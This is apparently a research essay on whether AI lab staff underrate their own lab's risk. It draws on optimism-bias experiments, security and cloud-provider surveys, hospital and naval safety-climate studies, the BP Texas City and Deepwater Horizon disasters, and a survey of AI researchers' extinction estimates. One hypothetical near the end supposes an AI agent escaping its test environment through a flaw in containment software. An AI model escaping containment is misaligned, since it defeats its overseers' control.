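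The analysts' belief that they were less biased than the average person might also have been partly correct. They showed less confirmation bias than the students, and the average person has probably never worked as a risk analyst. But if the analysts' self-ratings reflected real skill, those who rated themselves least biased should have had the least confirmation bias, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no such correlation. The people whose confirmation bias fell most during the training also showed no particular change in their blind spot. Staff at an AI lab with better safeguards could likewise be right to rate it as safer, but their confidence would be more convincing if it were higher at the labs that performed better in independent tests.

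Neither study asked for the probability of any harm to the participants or their employers. The training might therefore help developers test their lab's safety claims more carefully without changing their estimates of its risk. Practice alone may not help much either. Morewedge and colleagues note that people develop expert judgement more easily when the outcome is frequent and they get clear feedback. Weather forecasters, who can see the next day whether it rained, predict the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. A developer who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe may never get any feedback.

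### What raised people's estimates for themselves

People raised their estimates of their own risk most clearly when they were about to find out whether they were right. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe an experiment by Taylor and Shepperd (1998), who led students to believe that they would be tested for a medical condition. The researchers told some students that the condition had severe consequences and others that it did not. They first said that the results would take three or four weeks, but at the end of the session they said that the results would arrive in a few moments. Students who thought the condition was severe then stopped rating their own risk as lower than the average student's, because they raised their estimates for themselves and left their estimates for the average student unchanged.

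The students' health had not changed during the session, so they had no new evidence of a higher risk. Anxiety seems to explain the change in their estimates, because the effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences in anxiety. The change still brought their estimates closer to the right answer. The students presumably knew nothing that set them apart from their classmates, so their best estimate of their own risk was the same as their estimate for the average student.

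Students who did not expect to be tested stayed optimistic whether the condition sounded serious or mild. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also found eight studies that compared events of different severity, and in seven of them people were no less optimistic about the more severe events. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the events also differed in how common and how preventable they were. Still, they give little reason to expect that developers would rate their own lab less favourably if an AI catastrophe were described as more severe, for example as extinction instead of a major accident.

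Shepperd (2000) found a similar effect with exams. Students predicted their marks three weeks before an exam and again a few minutes before it. The second time, they lowered the prediction for themselves but not for the average student, although they still expected to do better than average. Some of them may simply have realised how little they had studied. Researchers have not always found the effect. Novice bungee jumpers about to jump seemed slightly less optimistic about injury than those who had just arrived at the site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

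Experiencing a harm can also raise people's estimates of their own risk. Burger and Palmer (1992) surveyed students at a university near the centre of a Californian earthquake. Three days after the earthquake, students did not think they were less likely than others to be seriously injured in a natural disaster. A second group, surveyed three months after the earthquake, thought they were less likely than others to be injured. The two groups differed in their estimates for themselves but not for others, which suggests that the earthquake had raised students' view of their own risk and that the effect had worn off within three months.

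A study of another earthquake suggests that the effect can last longer. Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega analysed ratings from students in Los Angeles, who answered up to eight times in the four months or so after the Northridge earthquake of 1994. Throughout that time, the students did not think they were less likely than their peers to be injured in an earthquake, though they remained optimistic about nine other misfortunes, including heart attacks, divorce and floods. The evidence is limited because nobody had asked the students before the earthquake, only 24 of the original 100 were still answering at the end, and each answer was only a single comparative rating.

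Personal experience can worry people, but it is sometimes also good evidence about their risk. In a study of AIDS risk by van der Velde, van der Pligt and Hooykaas (1994), people who had previously had a sexually transmitted disease gave higher estimates of their own risk than people who had not, but did not give higher estimates for others. Their higher estimates for themselves may have been justified, because their history could reflect behaviour that put them at greater risk.

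Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd suggest that attempts to change people's view of their own risk may work only to the extent that they worsen people's mood, for example by making them anxious. If that is true of developers, most warnings about AI lack the emotional effect that changed people's views in these experiments, because they describe a distant danger that isn't tied to anyone in particular. Staff would be more likely to raise their estimates of their own lab's risk just before getting the results of a serious test of its model, or just after an accident there. Even then, they might raise them only for the kind of failure they had seen, and the effect might fade within a few months.

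## Companies that rate their own information security above that of others

Most people in the debiasing experiments judged risks to their own health. The executives who run companies' computer systems are more like AI developers, because they have technical knowledge, judge an organisation, and are partly responsible for preventing the harm. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed such executives and found that they considered themselves less vulnerable to security breaches than others. This optimistic bias was larger when those they compared themselves with were distant and shared little information, and it was related to how much control they thought they had over the threats.

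The study began from a puzzle similar to the claim about AI developers. Security breaches were well publicized, yet researchers kept finding that managers had little awareness of the threat or commitment to dealing with it. In an earlier paper, the same researchers suggested that people may accept a security warning but assume it is meant for others who are more vulnerable. They did not question anyone both before and after a warning, so their results show a difference between two ratings but cannot show that publicity changed only one of them.

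That earlier paper, *I Am Fine but You Are Not* by Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2005), explains the theory and the questions in detail. The participants were 248 employed master's students in business. They answered four questions about the risk to their own computer system, such as how likely a security breach was to disrupt it in the next 12 months. They then answered the same questions about a friend they exchanged emails or files with, and about an average person of similar background they had no direct contact with. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), they rated the risk at an average of 3.88 for themselves, 4.27 for the friend and 4.85 for the average person.

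The middle of the scale, 4, was labeled "average", so the students rated their own risk as almost exactly "average" and the average person's risk as close to "somewhat high". If they took the label to mean the average person's risk, their main mistake was about other people. But they may have taken it to mean something else, such as average compared with other kinds of risk, so the ratings cannot show whether they underestimated the danger to themselves.

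Rhee and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance interviewed 329 computer users and then had technicians scan their machines. The users underestimated how many viruses and how much spyware they had, and overestimated how often they updated their virus protection. Founders have made a similar mistake about their own companies. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) found that 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their chances of survival above 70%, and a third were certain of success, but the actual survival rate was below 25%.

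### Distant and familiar comparison targets

When a comparison target is vague, people can choose whom to picture. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe Perloff and Fetzer's explanation that people asked about "the average person" think of someone especially likely to suffer the misfortune. People can't do this when asked about a particular friend, and they also know more about the precautions that friend takes. Klein adds that the bias is more likely when people have a stereotype of the typical victim. An executive asked about "other companies" may picture one that was in the news because hackers stole its customers' data. A developer asked about "other AI labs" may likewise picture the lab with the worst reputation.

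Executives may have good reason to rate familiar companies as safer than unfamiliar ones. A company presumably prefers to share information with firms it trusts, so its partners could be more careful than average. But an executive who knows nothing about a company has no reason to think it less safe than average. If the average risk of a breach in its industry is 4% a year, she should estimate 4% for that company, because she has no evidence for a higher figure such as 6%.

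A survey could ask AI developers who have changed employers to rate their current lab, a former one, and one they know only from the news. If they saw less difference between their current and former labs than between their current lab and the unfamiliar one, unfamiliarity would probably explain part of the usual gap between how developers rate their own lab and how they rate others. It might not explain all of it, because people may choose to work only at labs they already consider safe.

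### Perceived control

Rhee and colleagues draw on Skinner (1995), who distinguished three beliefs involved in thinking that one controls a risk: that one can prevent an outcome, that one has certain means, and that those means are enough. An engineer could know that her lab has a skilled team testing its models, yet be wrong to think that such testing catches the most dangerous faults. The control questions in the 2005 survey covered whether respondents had the means, ability and resources to protect their systems and could act to avoid a breach, but did not separately cover how well the usual protections work.

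The students rated their own control at 4.86 out of 7, a friend's at 4.62 and the average person's at 4.07. Those who felt more in control saw less risk to their own systems, with a correlation of −0.33. Rhee and colleagues also concluded that these students saw more risk to others, but this comes from a statistical model that holds constant how much control the students thought others had. Without that adjustment, the correlation between students' own control and their ratings of others' risk was only 0.02 for friends and 0.12 for the average person, so students who felt more in control differed from the rest mainly in how they rated their own risk.

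This mostly agrees with the health research. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found three studies that reported people's estimates of their own risk and of other people's risk separately. In all three, people who felt less in control gave higher estimates of their own risk, but the results for other people's risk were inconsistent. If developers respond in the same way, a new safeguard at their lab could lower their estimate of its risk without changing their estimate for a typical lab, even if every other lab had introduced the same safeguard.

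*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control over an event showed a larger optimistic bias. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe an earlier version of this analysis, which covered 21 studies and found a correlation of 0.49, meaning that perceived control was associated with about a quarter of the variation in the bias. This is a strong relationship for psychology, but it varied with the participants' nationality, whether they were students or in a high-risk group, and how the researchers measured the bias. It could be stronger or weaker among lab staff.

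A correlation also doesn't show whether feeling in control makes people optimistic, because people might first conclude that they are safe and then infer that they are in control. As of Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's 2001 review, no published experiment had changed people's sense of control to see whether the bias changed too.

People can feel in control even when the outcome is pure chance. In a study by Langer (1975), people strongly preferred lottery tickets they had picked themselves to tickets assigned at random. Klein and Kunda (1994) found that people preferred controllable risks to less dangerous uncontrollable ones, because they thought they were better than others at handling risks they could control. A developer might prefer a dangerous project at their own lab to a somewhat safer one at a rival for the same reason.

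### Why people who build safeguards may be more susceptible

Working on safeguards every day probably makes people more likely to overrate the control those safeguards provide. They can list the attacks they have blocked, but that list leaves out any that nobody has thought of. They also rarely see the equivalent work at other companies, so they can easily overlook it.

Chief information security officers may also benefit from sounding confident. *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), a study of these officers, describes their role as both superior and precarious, since they present themselves as protectors against threats that their colleagues poorly understand. It found that this identity motivated self-serving behaviour. An officer who says that the company is no safer than its rivals may seem to be admitting failure, even if that is the most accurate answer.

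MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Case for Lean Cybersecurity Leadership* describes a study of 34 executives responsible for managing cyber risk. For each of eight types of attack, they rated how harmful it could be and how well equipped they expected their own organisation, competitors and other peers to be to deal with it. They thought their own organisations were better equipped, and the difference was larger for more severe attacks, such as ransomware that makes a company's data unavailable. In most of the health studies, by contrast, severity made no difference. The researchers suspect that companies discuss severe attacks more often and that executives grow more confident the more they talk about them.

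The study used the Delphi technique, which aims to bring participants to a consensus, so the 34 answers were not fully independent. Some executives may also have been more worried than they appeared. Participants said that what they told superiors and boards might be overconfident and hide real concerns, and one said, "You need to project confidence". An AI developer may likewise give a journalist a lower estimate of their own lab's risk than they would give a close friend. An anonymous survey would reduce this problem, though staff at a small lab might still worry that they could be identified.

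The executives' answers also suggested that people can pass responsibility up a hierarchy without anyone taking charge of it. Employees assume that the IT department keeps their systems safe, the department relies on its manager, and the manager relies on more senior executives. Those executives then reassure the board, sometimes without knowing all the technical problems. At an AI lab, an engineer could feel safe because a safety team exists, while the safety team assumes that executives will delay a release if necessary. Each could sincerely rate their own lab's risk as low because they expect the others to act.

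### Cloud providers and their potential customers

Cloud providers store and process other companies' data, so their security failures harm their customers as well as themselves. This makes them a closer match for AI labs than companies that protect only their own files. In *Cloud Computing Providers' Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks*, Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann (2013) followed providers over time using mixed methods and concluded that they significantly underestimated their services' exposure to security risks, which made them less inclined to add protections. The providers' overconfidence in their own control over the risks was a major cause of this optimism.

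*The Inhibiting Role of Unrealistic Optimism in Providers' IT Security Risk Management* (Loske, 2015) developed this work and analysed absolute and comparative optimism separately. Assessing absolute optimism requires some measure of the true risk, which was hard to find. *Perceived IT Security Risks in Cloud Adoption* (Loske, Widjaja and colleagues, 2014) acknowledges that cloud computing was too new for historical data to give an objective figure. Any claim that providers underestimated their absolute risk therefore depends on the quality of the measure the researchers used instead.

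Companies that rate their own risk as low may plan fewer new safeguards because they are already well protected. For example, a provider that already encrypts all its customers' data has good reason to report a lower risk and plan fewer new measures than a provider that does not. A researcher who looked only at the plans could mistake the better-protected company for the complacent one. Following companies over time helps to show whether the low rating came before the decision not to add safeguards, but the researcher still needs to know what safeguards each company had at the start.

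People who are optimistic about their security do not always protect themselves less. *Factors Influencing Security Incidents on Personal Computing Devices* (2021) studied employees who connected to their organisations' systems from their own computers. Those with more optimistic bias applied more protective measures, though users still had security incidents. Some optimistic employees may have felt that way because they had protected their computers, and may have overestimated how much the protection helped.

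In the 2014 study, Loske and colleagues compared providers' ratings with those of potential customers. They sent a questionnaire to all 247 cloud providers they could identify in one European country and analysed answers from 72. They then contacted 6,000 companies and asked each to choose one of the participating providers' services. Their final sample contained 304 companies that had looked closely at cloud computing but were not using it. Both sides used seven-point scales to rate six kinds of risk, such as unauthorised people reading the data or the service being unavailable.

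The potential customers rated the risks 2.81 points higher on average, almost half of the six-point range. The difference was largest for confidentiality, at 3.53 points, and smallest for unauthorised changes to data, at 2.40. Loske and colleagues suggest that providers' managers worry less about staff misusing data because they know and trust their own employees. That trust is weak evidence that the employees are honest, because a dishonest employee would try to seem trustworthy.

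The choice of respondents may have exaggerated the disagreement. Loske and colleagues excluded companies that already used the services, leaving those that had examined cloud computing but not adopted it. Some had probably decided against it because they were worried about security. A similar study of AI would compare lab employees' estimates with those of people who had considered using the lab's models and decided not to.

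The providers rated only their own services, so even a representative sample of customers would not have shown that the providers thought themselves safer than their rivals. A manager who thought all cloud services were equally safe would have disagreed with customers just as much as one who trusted only his own. The disagreement also does not show who was right, because the providers knew more about their procedures but had more reason to defend them. Loske and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign that providers may have underestimated the risk, and advise providers to check their assessments with independent security experts.

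Their analysis also shows a statistical problem that could affect any survey of AI labs. They found that customers who disagreed more with the provider saw more risk in the service. But they calculated disagreement from the customer's and provider's ratings, so a customer who gave a higher rating automatically disagreed more. Similarly, developers who give higher estimates for a typical lab will tend, simply by arithmetic, to have larger gaps between that estimate and the one for their own lab, even if the two estimates are unrelated.

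### When confidence reflects real control

A link between control and optimism would exist even if everyone judged their own security perfectly. Suppose half the companies in an industry install security updates promptly and have a 2% annual risk of a serious breach, while the rest delay and have a 10% risk, making the average 6%. Managers at the prompt companies would correctly report more control and a risk four percentage points below average, while those at the slow companies would correctly report less control and a risk four points above it. Perceived control would then predict the ratings exactly, even though no manager was biased.

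The average rating would be more informative than the correlation. If managers at both kinds of company gave 2% for their own company and 6% for the average company, those at the slow companies would be wrong. But the averages would show bias only if the slow companies also answered the survey. Executives who agree to discuss security may well work for better-protected companies, though the opposite is also possible. In the 2014 cloud study, one of the most common reasons providers gave for refusing to take part was that company policy forbade surveys on security grounds.

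Researchers could settle more of these questions by comparing managers' ratings with an outside inspection. *Perception deception*, a case study of one financial institution, comes close to this. The researchers interviewed 24 employees, from tellers to executives, read internal policies and examiners' reports, and observed the staff at work and the premises after hours. They found that the executives were too optimistic about the institution's information security and had set their security priorities accordingly, which left it more exposed. Because the study covered only one institution, it could not show whether the executives were also wrong about how its security compared with that of others.

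Known breaches would be a poorer check than an inspection, because companies fail to notice some breaches and do not report others. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of a breach each year and would notice 90% of breaches, while a careless one has a 30% chance but would notice 20%. The careful company then has a 9% chance of recording a breach and the careless one 6%, so a researcher who trusted the records would conclude that the careless company was safer. An AI lab that tests its models thoroughly could also report more instances of dangerous behaviour than a lab that hardly looks for it, so outside reviewers would need to examine the labs' methods as well as their recorded incidents.

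MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recommends that companies share information about attacks anonymously, so that each can see how its defences compare with those of its peers. Information about peers also helped in the earlier experiment on students' health risks. The benefit would depend heavily on what the companies share. If every company rated its own risk at 2 out of 7 and shared only that rating, each would see that the others were just as confident and have less reason to think itself safer, but they could all still be underestimating the risk.

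## Safety surveys in hospitals, refineries and on an oil rig

Executives see only part of what happens in their companies, and when they rate those companies' safety they are partly rating their own work. Hospitals, navies and oil companies have asked nurses, pilots and drilling crews similar questions. Their surveys measure safety climate, which is how seriously staff say their workplace takes safety. Investigators have also examined some of these workplaces after a disaster, and their findings can be used to check some of what the staff said.

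### What the surveys ask

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released its Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture in 2004, and hospitals in the United States and abroad have adopted it widely. *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, by Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues, describes the development of the current version, which has 32 questions on ten topics, such as whether staff speak up when they see something unsafe, whether supervisors encourage shortcuts, and whether there are enough people to do the work. Staff answer on five-point scales, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or from "never" to "always". In a separate question, they rate their own unit's safety from "poor" to "excellent".

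A question's score is the percentage of respondents who answer positively, and a topic's score is the average of its questions' scores. Neither score distinguishes neutral answers from negative ones. If 70% of staff on each of two wards agree that their supervisor takes safety suggestions seriously, both wards score 70%, even if the rest are neutral on the first ward and strongly disagree on the second. Some researchers instead count "problematic" answers, those that suggest a poor safety climate, and they would rate the second ward as worse.

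The wording of survey questions can change scores considerably. In 2017, Sorra and colleagues tested a redrafted questionnaire in 44 hospitals, randomly giving staff in each unit the old or new version. The new version scored 17 percentage points higher on average. The team revised it again, and in a second trial it still scored higher on most questions, by an average of seven points. So if an AI lab wrote its own questionnaire and reported that 80% of the answers were positive, outsiders would learn very little unless other labs had used the same questions.

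Many employees also cannot know the answer. The current hospital survey lets them choose "does not apply or don't know", and in the second trial about 35% did so when asked how often colleagues reported mistakes that had not harmed a patient. Most of those who chose it had no contact with patients. Without that option, their guesses would have been counted equally with answers that nurses based on experience.

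These surveys are limited as evidence about AI developers mainly because staff describe only their own workplace. A nurse answers questions about her unit, her supervisor and her hospital, but not about other hospitals or medicine in general. Her answers therefore resemble a developer's risk estimate for their own lab, with no estimate for a typical lab to compare it with. They resemble it only loosely, because she never gives a probability of harm.

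According to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, each hospital that submits its results receives a report comparing them with the average for all participating hospitals. In a sample that AHRQ presented in 2024, a hospital scored 65% against an average of 71%. The average is based on what staff said about their own hospitals, so it does not show what this hospital's staff believe about the others. The survey could measure that by asking staff to guess the average before they see it. If they guessed 60%, they would be placing their hospital above the average when it actually scored below it. AI labs could do the same if they all used one questionnaire.

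### Hospital staff and naval aviators

Naval aviation is dangerous but has a good safety record, so it is a demanding standard for hospitals. In *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (2003), Gaba, Singer and colleagues compared employees of 15 hospitals with aviators in 226 squadrons, using 23 similar questions from the separate surveys each group had completed. Among hospital staff, 17.5% of answers were problematic, about three times the aviators' 5.6%. The figure was 20.9% in the most hazardous parts of the hospitals, such as emergency departments and operating rooms.

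A larger comparison from around 2007, with 67 US hospitals and 35 squadrons, again found that the safety climate was about three times better among the aviators. 82% of the aviators responded, but only 41% of the hospital workers did. The true difference was smaller if the most dissatisfied hospital workers were the most likely to reply, and larger if they were too busy or too discouraged to reply.

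The aviators may well have been right about their own safety. In 1953 naval aviation had 2,266 major aircraft accidents, which killed 423 people, according to the healthcare magazine PSQH. In 2004 it had 30 accidents in the most serious class. The two categories may not match exactly, and better aircraft explain some of the improvement, but a pilot who knew this record had good reason to think the navy took safety seriously. Aviators may also have been reluctant to criticise their squadron on a form the navy would collect. The survey answers alone cannot show how much of their reported confidence came from the safety record and how much from this reluctance.

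Staff in emergency departments and operating rooms gave more problematic answers than hospital staff overall, which doesn't fit the idea that people who handle a danger every day grow too confident about it. They may have seen more go wrong, or their departments may have been less safe. At an AI lab, the people who attack new models to find weaknesses could similarly be its harshest critics, even though feeling in control tends to make people optimistic. A survey would miss this if it reported only an average for the whole lab.

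### Rank and distance

Managers tend to rate safety higher than the people they manage do. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* reports that 7.45% of managers' answers were problematic, the lowest share of any job type, while physicians had the highest at 10.19%. Both figures are adjusted for other differences between respondents and between hospitals. In an early edition of AHRQ's database, 26% of administrators and managers gave their work area the top grade for patient safety, compared with 17% of nurses. But so did 30% of therapists, so rank is only part of the explanation.

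Managers might see fewer failures because staff hide them or fix them before anyone senior hears about them. They might also rate safety generously because they decide staffing and budgets themselves. Or their ratings might be more accurate because they know about precautions that nurses never see. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI lab's staff, some of whom have spoken out publicly, share the chief executive's view of the lab.

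The latest US data, from 2024, cover 284,036 people in 445 hospitals. Tyler, Yalden and Fan (2024) report in *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* that 68% rated their own unit's safety as "excellent" or "very good". They were not comparing their unit with an average, so the result does not show that most people think their unit is safer than average. If two-thirds of the units really were very good, everyone could be right.

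According to AONL's summary, *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, 80% of surveyed hospital staff said that their supervisors or clinical leaders considered safety suggestions, addressed concerns and did not encourage shortcuts. Only 64% said that staff were treated fairly and supported after mistakes, and 55% said that there were enough people for the workload.

The Chinese survey found little sign that staff also trust the people close to them more than those higher up. Averaged across topics, about 6.5% of physicians' answers about the hospital as a whole were problematic, compared with 6.0% of their answers about their own unit. The worst hospital-level topic by far was resources for safety, at 12.25%.

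Since people can trust one part of their workplace and not another, a survey of AI developers would need to define "own lab". An engineer might trust her team's tests but doubt that executives would delay a release because of the results. She could honestly rate the risk from her team's work as low and the risk from the company's as higher.

The US results also come from hospitals that volunteered. The American Hospital Association estimates that the country has 6,193 hospitals, so the 445 in the 2024 edition are about 7% of them. AHRQ warns that a self-selected group may give biased estimates. Security surveys have the same problem if mainly the better-protected companies reply.

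### Whether the scores predict accidents

Higher survey scores are associated with better results for patients. Sorra and colleagues list studies that linked higher scores on the original hospital survey to fewer infections after colon surgery, fewer hospital-acquired conditions, lower readmission rates and fewer adverse events. These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, since nurses who have seen infections fall have good reason to say that their hospital takes safety seriously.

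Evidence from aviation is thin. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* reviewed 23 studies of commercial and military flying and found that most had not tested whether their questionnaires could distinguish safer organisations from less safe ones. *Leadership and Safety Climate*, a thesis on US Navy and Marine Corps squadrons that fly the F/A-18 fighter, drew on 20,000 survey responses and on research inside only four squadrons. It reported a preliminary causal link between climate and safety performance. It also found that the navy's programme for reducing accidents had little correlation with improvements in climate.

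Major accidents are much harder to predict than infections because they are rare. Suppose researchers survey 100 refineries. Half score well and have a 1% chance of a major explosion each year, while the other half score badly and have a 2% chance. Although the low-scoring sites are twice as dangerous, over ten years researchers would expect about five explosions in the first group and ten in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Few industries have 100 similar sites and ten years of consistent surveys, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. For disasters, the best evidence comes from closely investigated single cases.

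### BP's five US refineries

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture at its US refineries, and BP set up a panel under former secretary of state James Baker. The panel interviewed people, visited refineries, surveyed staff and read internal documents (Rodriguez, 2011, *Impact of BP Baker Report*).

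*Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007) reports that the panel judged some refineries far more effective than others at promoting process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, but found significant problems with the safety culture at all five. Here too, managers generally gave more favourable answers than operators and maintenance workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reached a similar verdict and blamed the disaster on failings at every level of the company.

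The survey came after the explosion, so it cannot show whether workers at Texas City had seen the danger coming. The other four refineries are more relevant to the claim about AI developers, because their staff had just heard about a disaster at another site in the same company. Someone at the best of the four could truthfully have said "we are safer than Texas City" and still have underestimated the risk at their own site. The panel found significant problems at that refinery too, so its staff would have been wrong to conclude that they had nothing to learn from the explosion.

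BP had greatly reduced injuries to individual workers, and the panel concluded that the company had mistaken this for evidence of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. Personal safety and process safety depend on different precautions. Handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts, but they don't stop a vessel from overfilling with flammable liquid.

Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. A campaign about handrails and gloves cuts the injuries to 20. If the managers fund it by postponing maintenance, and the chance of an explosion rises to 2%, expected deaths double from 0.15 to 0.30 a year. The injury chart would still show the refinery's best year ever, and in all likelihood there would be no explosion that year to reveal the higher risk.

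The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that a long period without a process accident can make staff complacent. They may lose track of what their safety systems are for, let them deteriorate and come to accept departures from safe procedure. "People can forget to be afraid," the panel wrote. Huber (2009), in *Learning from organizational incidents*, describes a chemical company that had had almost no recent incidents but was poorly prepared for future risks and for many everyday problems that people there already knew about. It often sacrificed safety to meet urgent production goals.

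An AI lab can make its own version of the injury chart by counting how often its models give users offensive or dangerous answers. If the number fell with each release, that would be a real improvement for users, but it would be evidence about the risk of a catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both bad answers and catastrophes. Staff who see the chart every month may not consider whether they do.

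### The crew of the Deepwater Horizon

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, criticised their own workplace before it exploded. Transocean owned the rig and leased it to BP. Between March 12 and 16, 2010, two inspectors from Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, held focus groups and individual interviews there with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman. The rig exploded on April 20, killing 11 people. Of the 126 people aboard that day, 79 worked for Transocean, about twice the number interviewed in March.

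Urbina (2010), in *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, wrote that many of the workers feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, thought that company plans were not carried out properly and "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig". Some blamed unreliable equipment on managers who put drilling ahead of planned maintenance. One pointed out that the rig had never been in dry dock in its nine years.

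Yet *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* (2010) reported that the survey's summary called the rig's overall safety management "relatively strong" and noted that workers thought very highly of the managers on board. Workers can respect the people who run their rig while believing that the company neglects its equipment, just as US hospital staff rate their supervisors much higher than their staffing levels. A reader who saw only the overall verdict would have missed the survey's most useful findings.

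Later findings supported several of the complaints. Urbina also reported that a separate assessment commissioned by Transocean found that many key components had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines required an inspection every three to five years. These components included parts of the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal a well that goes out of control. According to *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011), the Coast Guard then concluded that poor maintenance, inadequate training and the bypassing of alarms and automatic shutdown systems had stopped the crew from shutting down the well. The workers had reported poor maintenance and unsafe behaviour about five weeks before the blowout, although they had not predicted it.

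The rig's accident record gave no such warning. A Transocean spokesperson said that the rig had gone seven consecutive years without a lost-time incident (an injury that keeps someone off work) or a major environmental event. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* asks how a company could boast of such a record when its workers were afraid to report mistakes. The injury figures may have been accurate, since a broken leg is hard to hide. But workers could much more easily keep quiet about a bypassed alarm or a near miss, and reports of those events would have helped managers foresee a blowout.

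The fear of reprisals may have extended beyond this rig. Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010) quotes an unpublished report in which Britain's workplace safety regulator described Transocean's culture in the North Sea as one of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". The regulator had warned the company two months before the explosion. Policies that aim for zero accidents can make this fear worse, because every report then counts as a failure and people learn to keep bad news to themselves.

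The Deepwater Horizon is therefore a counterexample to the idea that people always think well of their own workplace. But AI developers may lack the conditions that helped its crew recognize and admit danger. The crew could see worn equipment, whereas dangerous tendencies in a model are harder to detect than rust on a valve. They would also be the first to die in an accident, while a lab's model could harm people anywhere. And they spoke in confidence to outsiders, who recorded worries that some of the crew would have been afraid to report to the company.

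The published accounts describe only what the workers thought of their own rig and company. A worker who called his rig dangerous might still have believed most other rigs were more dangerous.

### Distancing through differencing

Richard Cook and David Woods, who study how complex systems fail, described in 2006 how people can hear of an accident elsewhere and learn nothing from it. They called this "distancing through differencing". People list real and imagined differences in equipment, staff and circumstances between their own workplace and the one where the accident happened, and conclude that the accident has no lessons for them.

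Their example was a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance of a machine in the clean room of a large factory that made high-technology products. The safety systems detected the fire, shut off the flow of chemicals and put it out. People at the factory knew about a similar fire at one of the company's plants abroad, but had seen little to learn from it because it involved other people in another place. Workers who used the same area on a different shift dismissed the new fire in a similar way, attributing it to the poorer skills of the shift on duty.

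The organisation was well run by almost any standard, and the people who took too narrow a view of the earlier fire included managers and safety officers as well as workers. This case is closer to the claim about AI developers than any of the surveys, because it includes a specific warning, people who accepted that the accident had happened, and reasoning that left their view of their own workplace unchanged. But it is a single case, chosen because it illustrated the problem, and nobody recorded how risky the staff thought their own plant or a typical one was before and after the earlier fire. It can explain how a warning might fail to change developers' estimate of the risk from their own lab, but not how often this happens.

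Chemical engineers have used similar reasoning about the Texas City accident. A training text from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that the accident "does not readily transfer across the pond" because of differences in engineering, culture and regulation. It still recommends the accident as an excellent example for studying the layout of a plant's pipework. The differences may be real, since British refineries work under different rules.

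A reader can judge such a list by asking whether each difference would have prevented the accident. Suppose a refinery tank overflows because its only level gauge sticks. A refinery in another country may have a stricter regulator, newer buildings and better-trained operators. If its tanks also have a single gauge that can stick, those advantages may not help much, because even a good operator would be reading a false level. A second, independent gauge that could reveal the error would be a much better reason for confidence than all the other differences together.

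AI labs can always find differences of this kind. If an AI agent at one company escaped its test environment through a flaw in the containment software, engineers at a second company could say that they train their models differently, employ more safety researchers and have never had such an incident. Even if all of that were true, they would still need to find out whether their own test environment has the same flaw.

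Some organisations do learn from accidents elsewhere. In April 2007 the US Department of Energy (2007) sent its own facilities an advisory on the Baker panel's findings, on the grounds that the weaknesses at BP's refineries concerned areas that mattered for safety at its sites too. The panel had urged other companies to examine their own safety culture and oversight, writing that it was "under no illusion" that such failings were limited to BP. Such learning can easily fail even within one firm. In the chemical company Huber studied, small units each drew lessons from their own incidents, but the company as a whole learned little from any of them.

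## What AI researchers say about risk from the field

Hospital and refinery surveys ask staff only about their own workplace. Surveys of AI researchers have the opposite limitation, because they ask about AI as a whole and almost never about the respondent's employer. They are useful evidence of how researchers estimate field-wide risk, how much those estimates depend on question wording, and whether arguments can change them.

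### Asking for a probability of extinction

In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in California, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The team emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people who were already worried, and offered most recipients $50 to take part. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those with working addresses.

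Nearly everyone answered a question about extremely bad outcomes, and each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction, or disempowering humanity as severely and permanently | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
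| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Summarizing the results as "researchers think the risk is 5%" therefore hides much disagreement.

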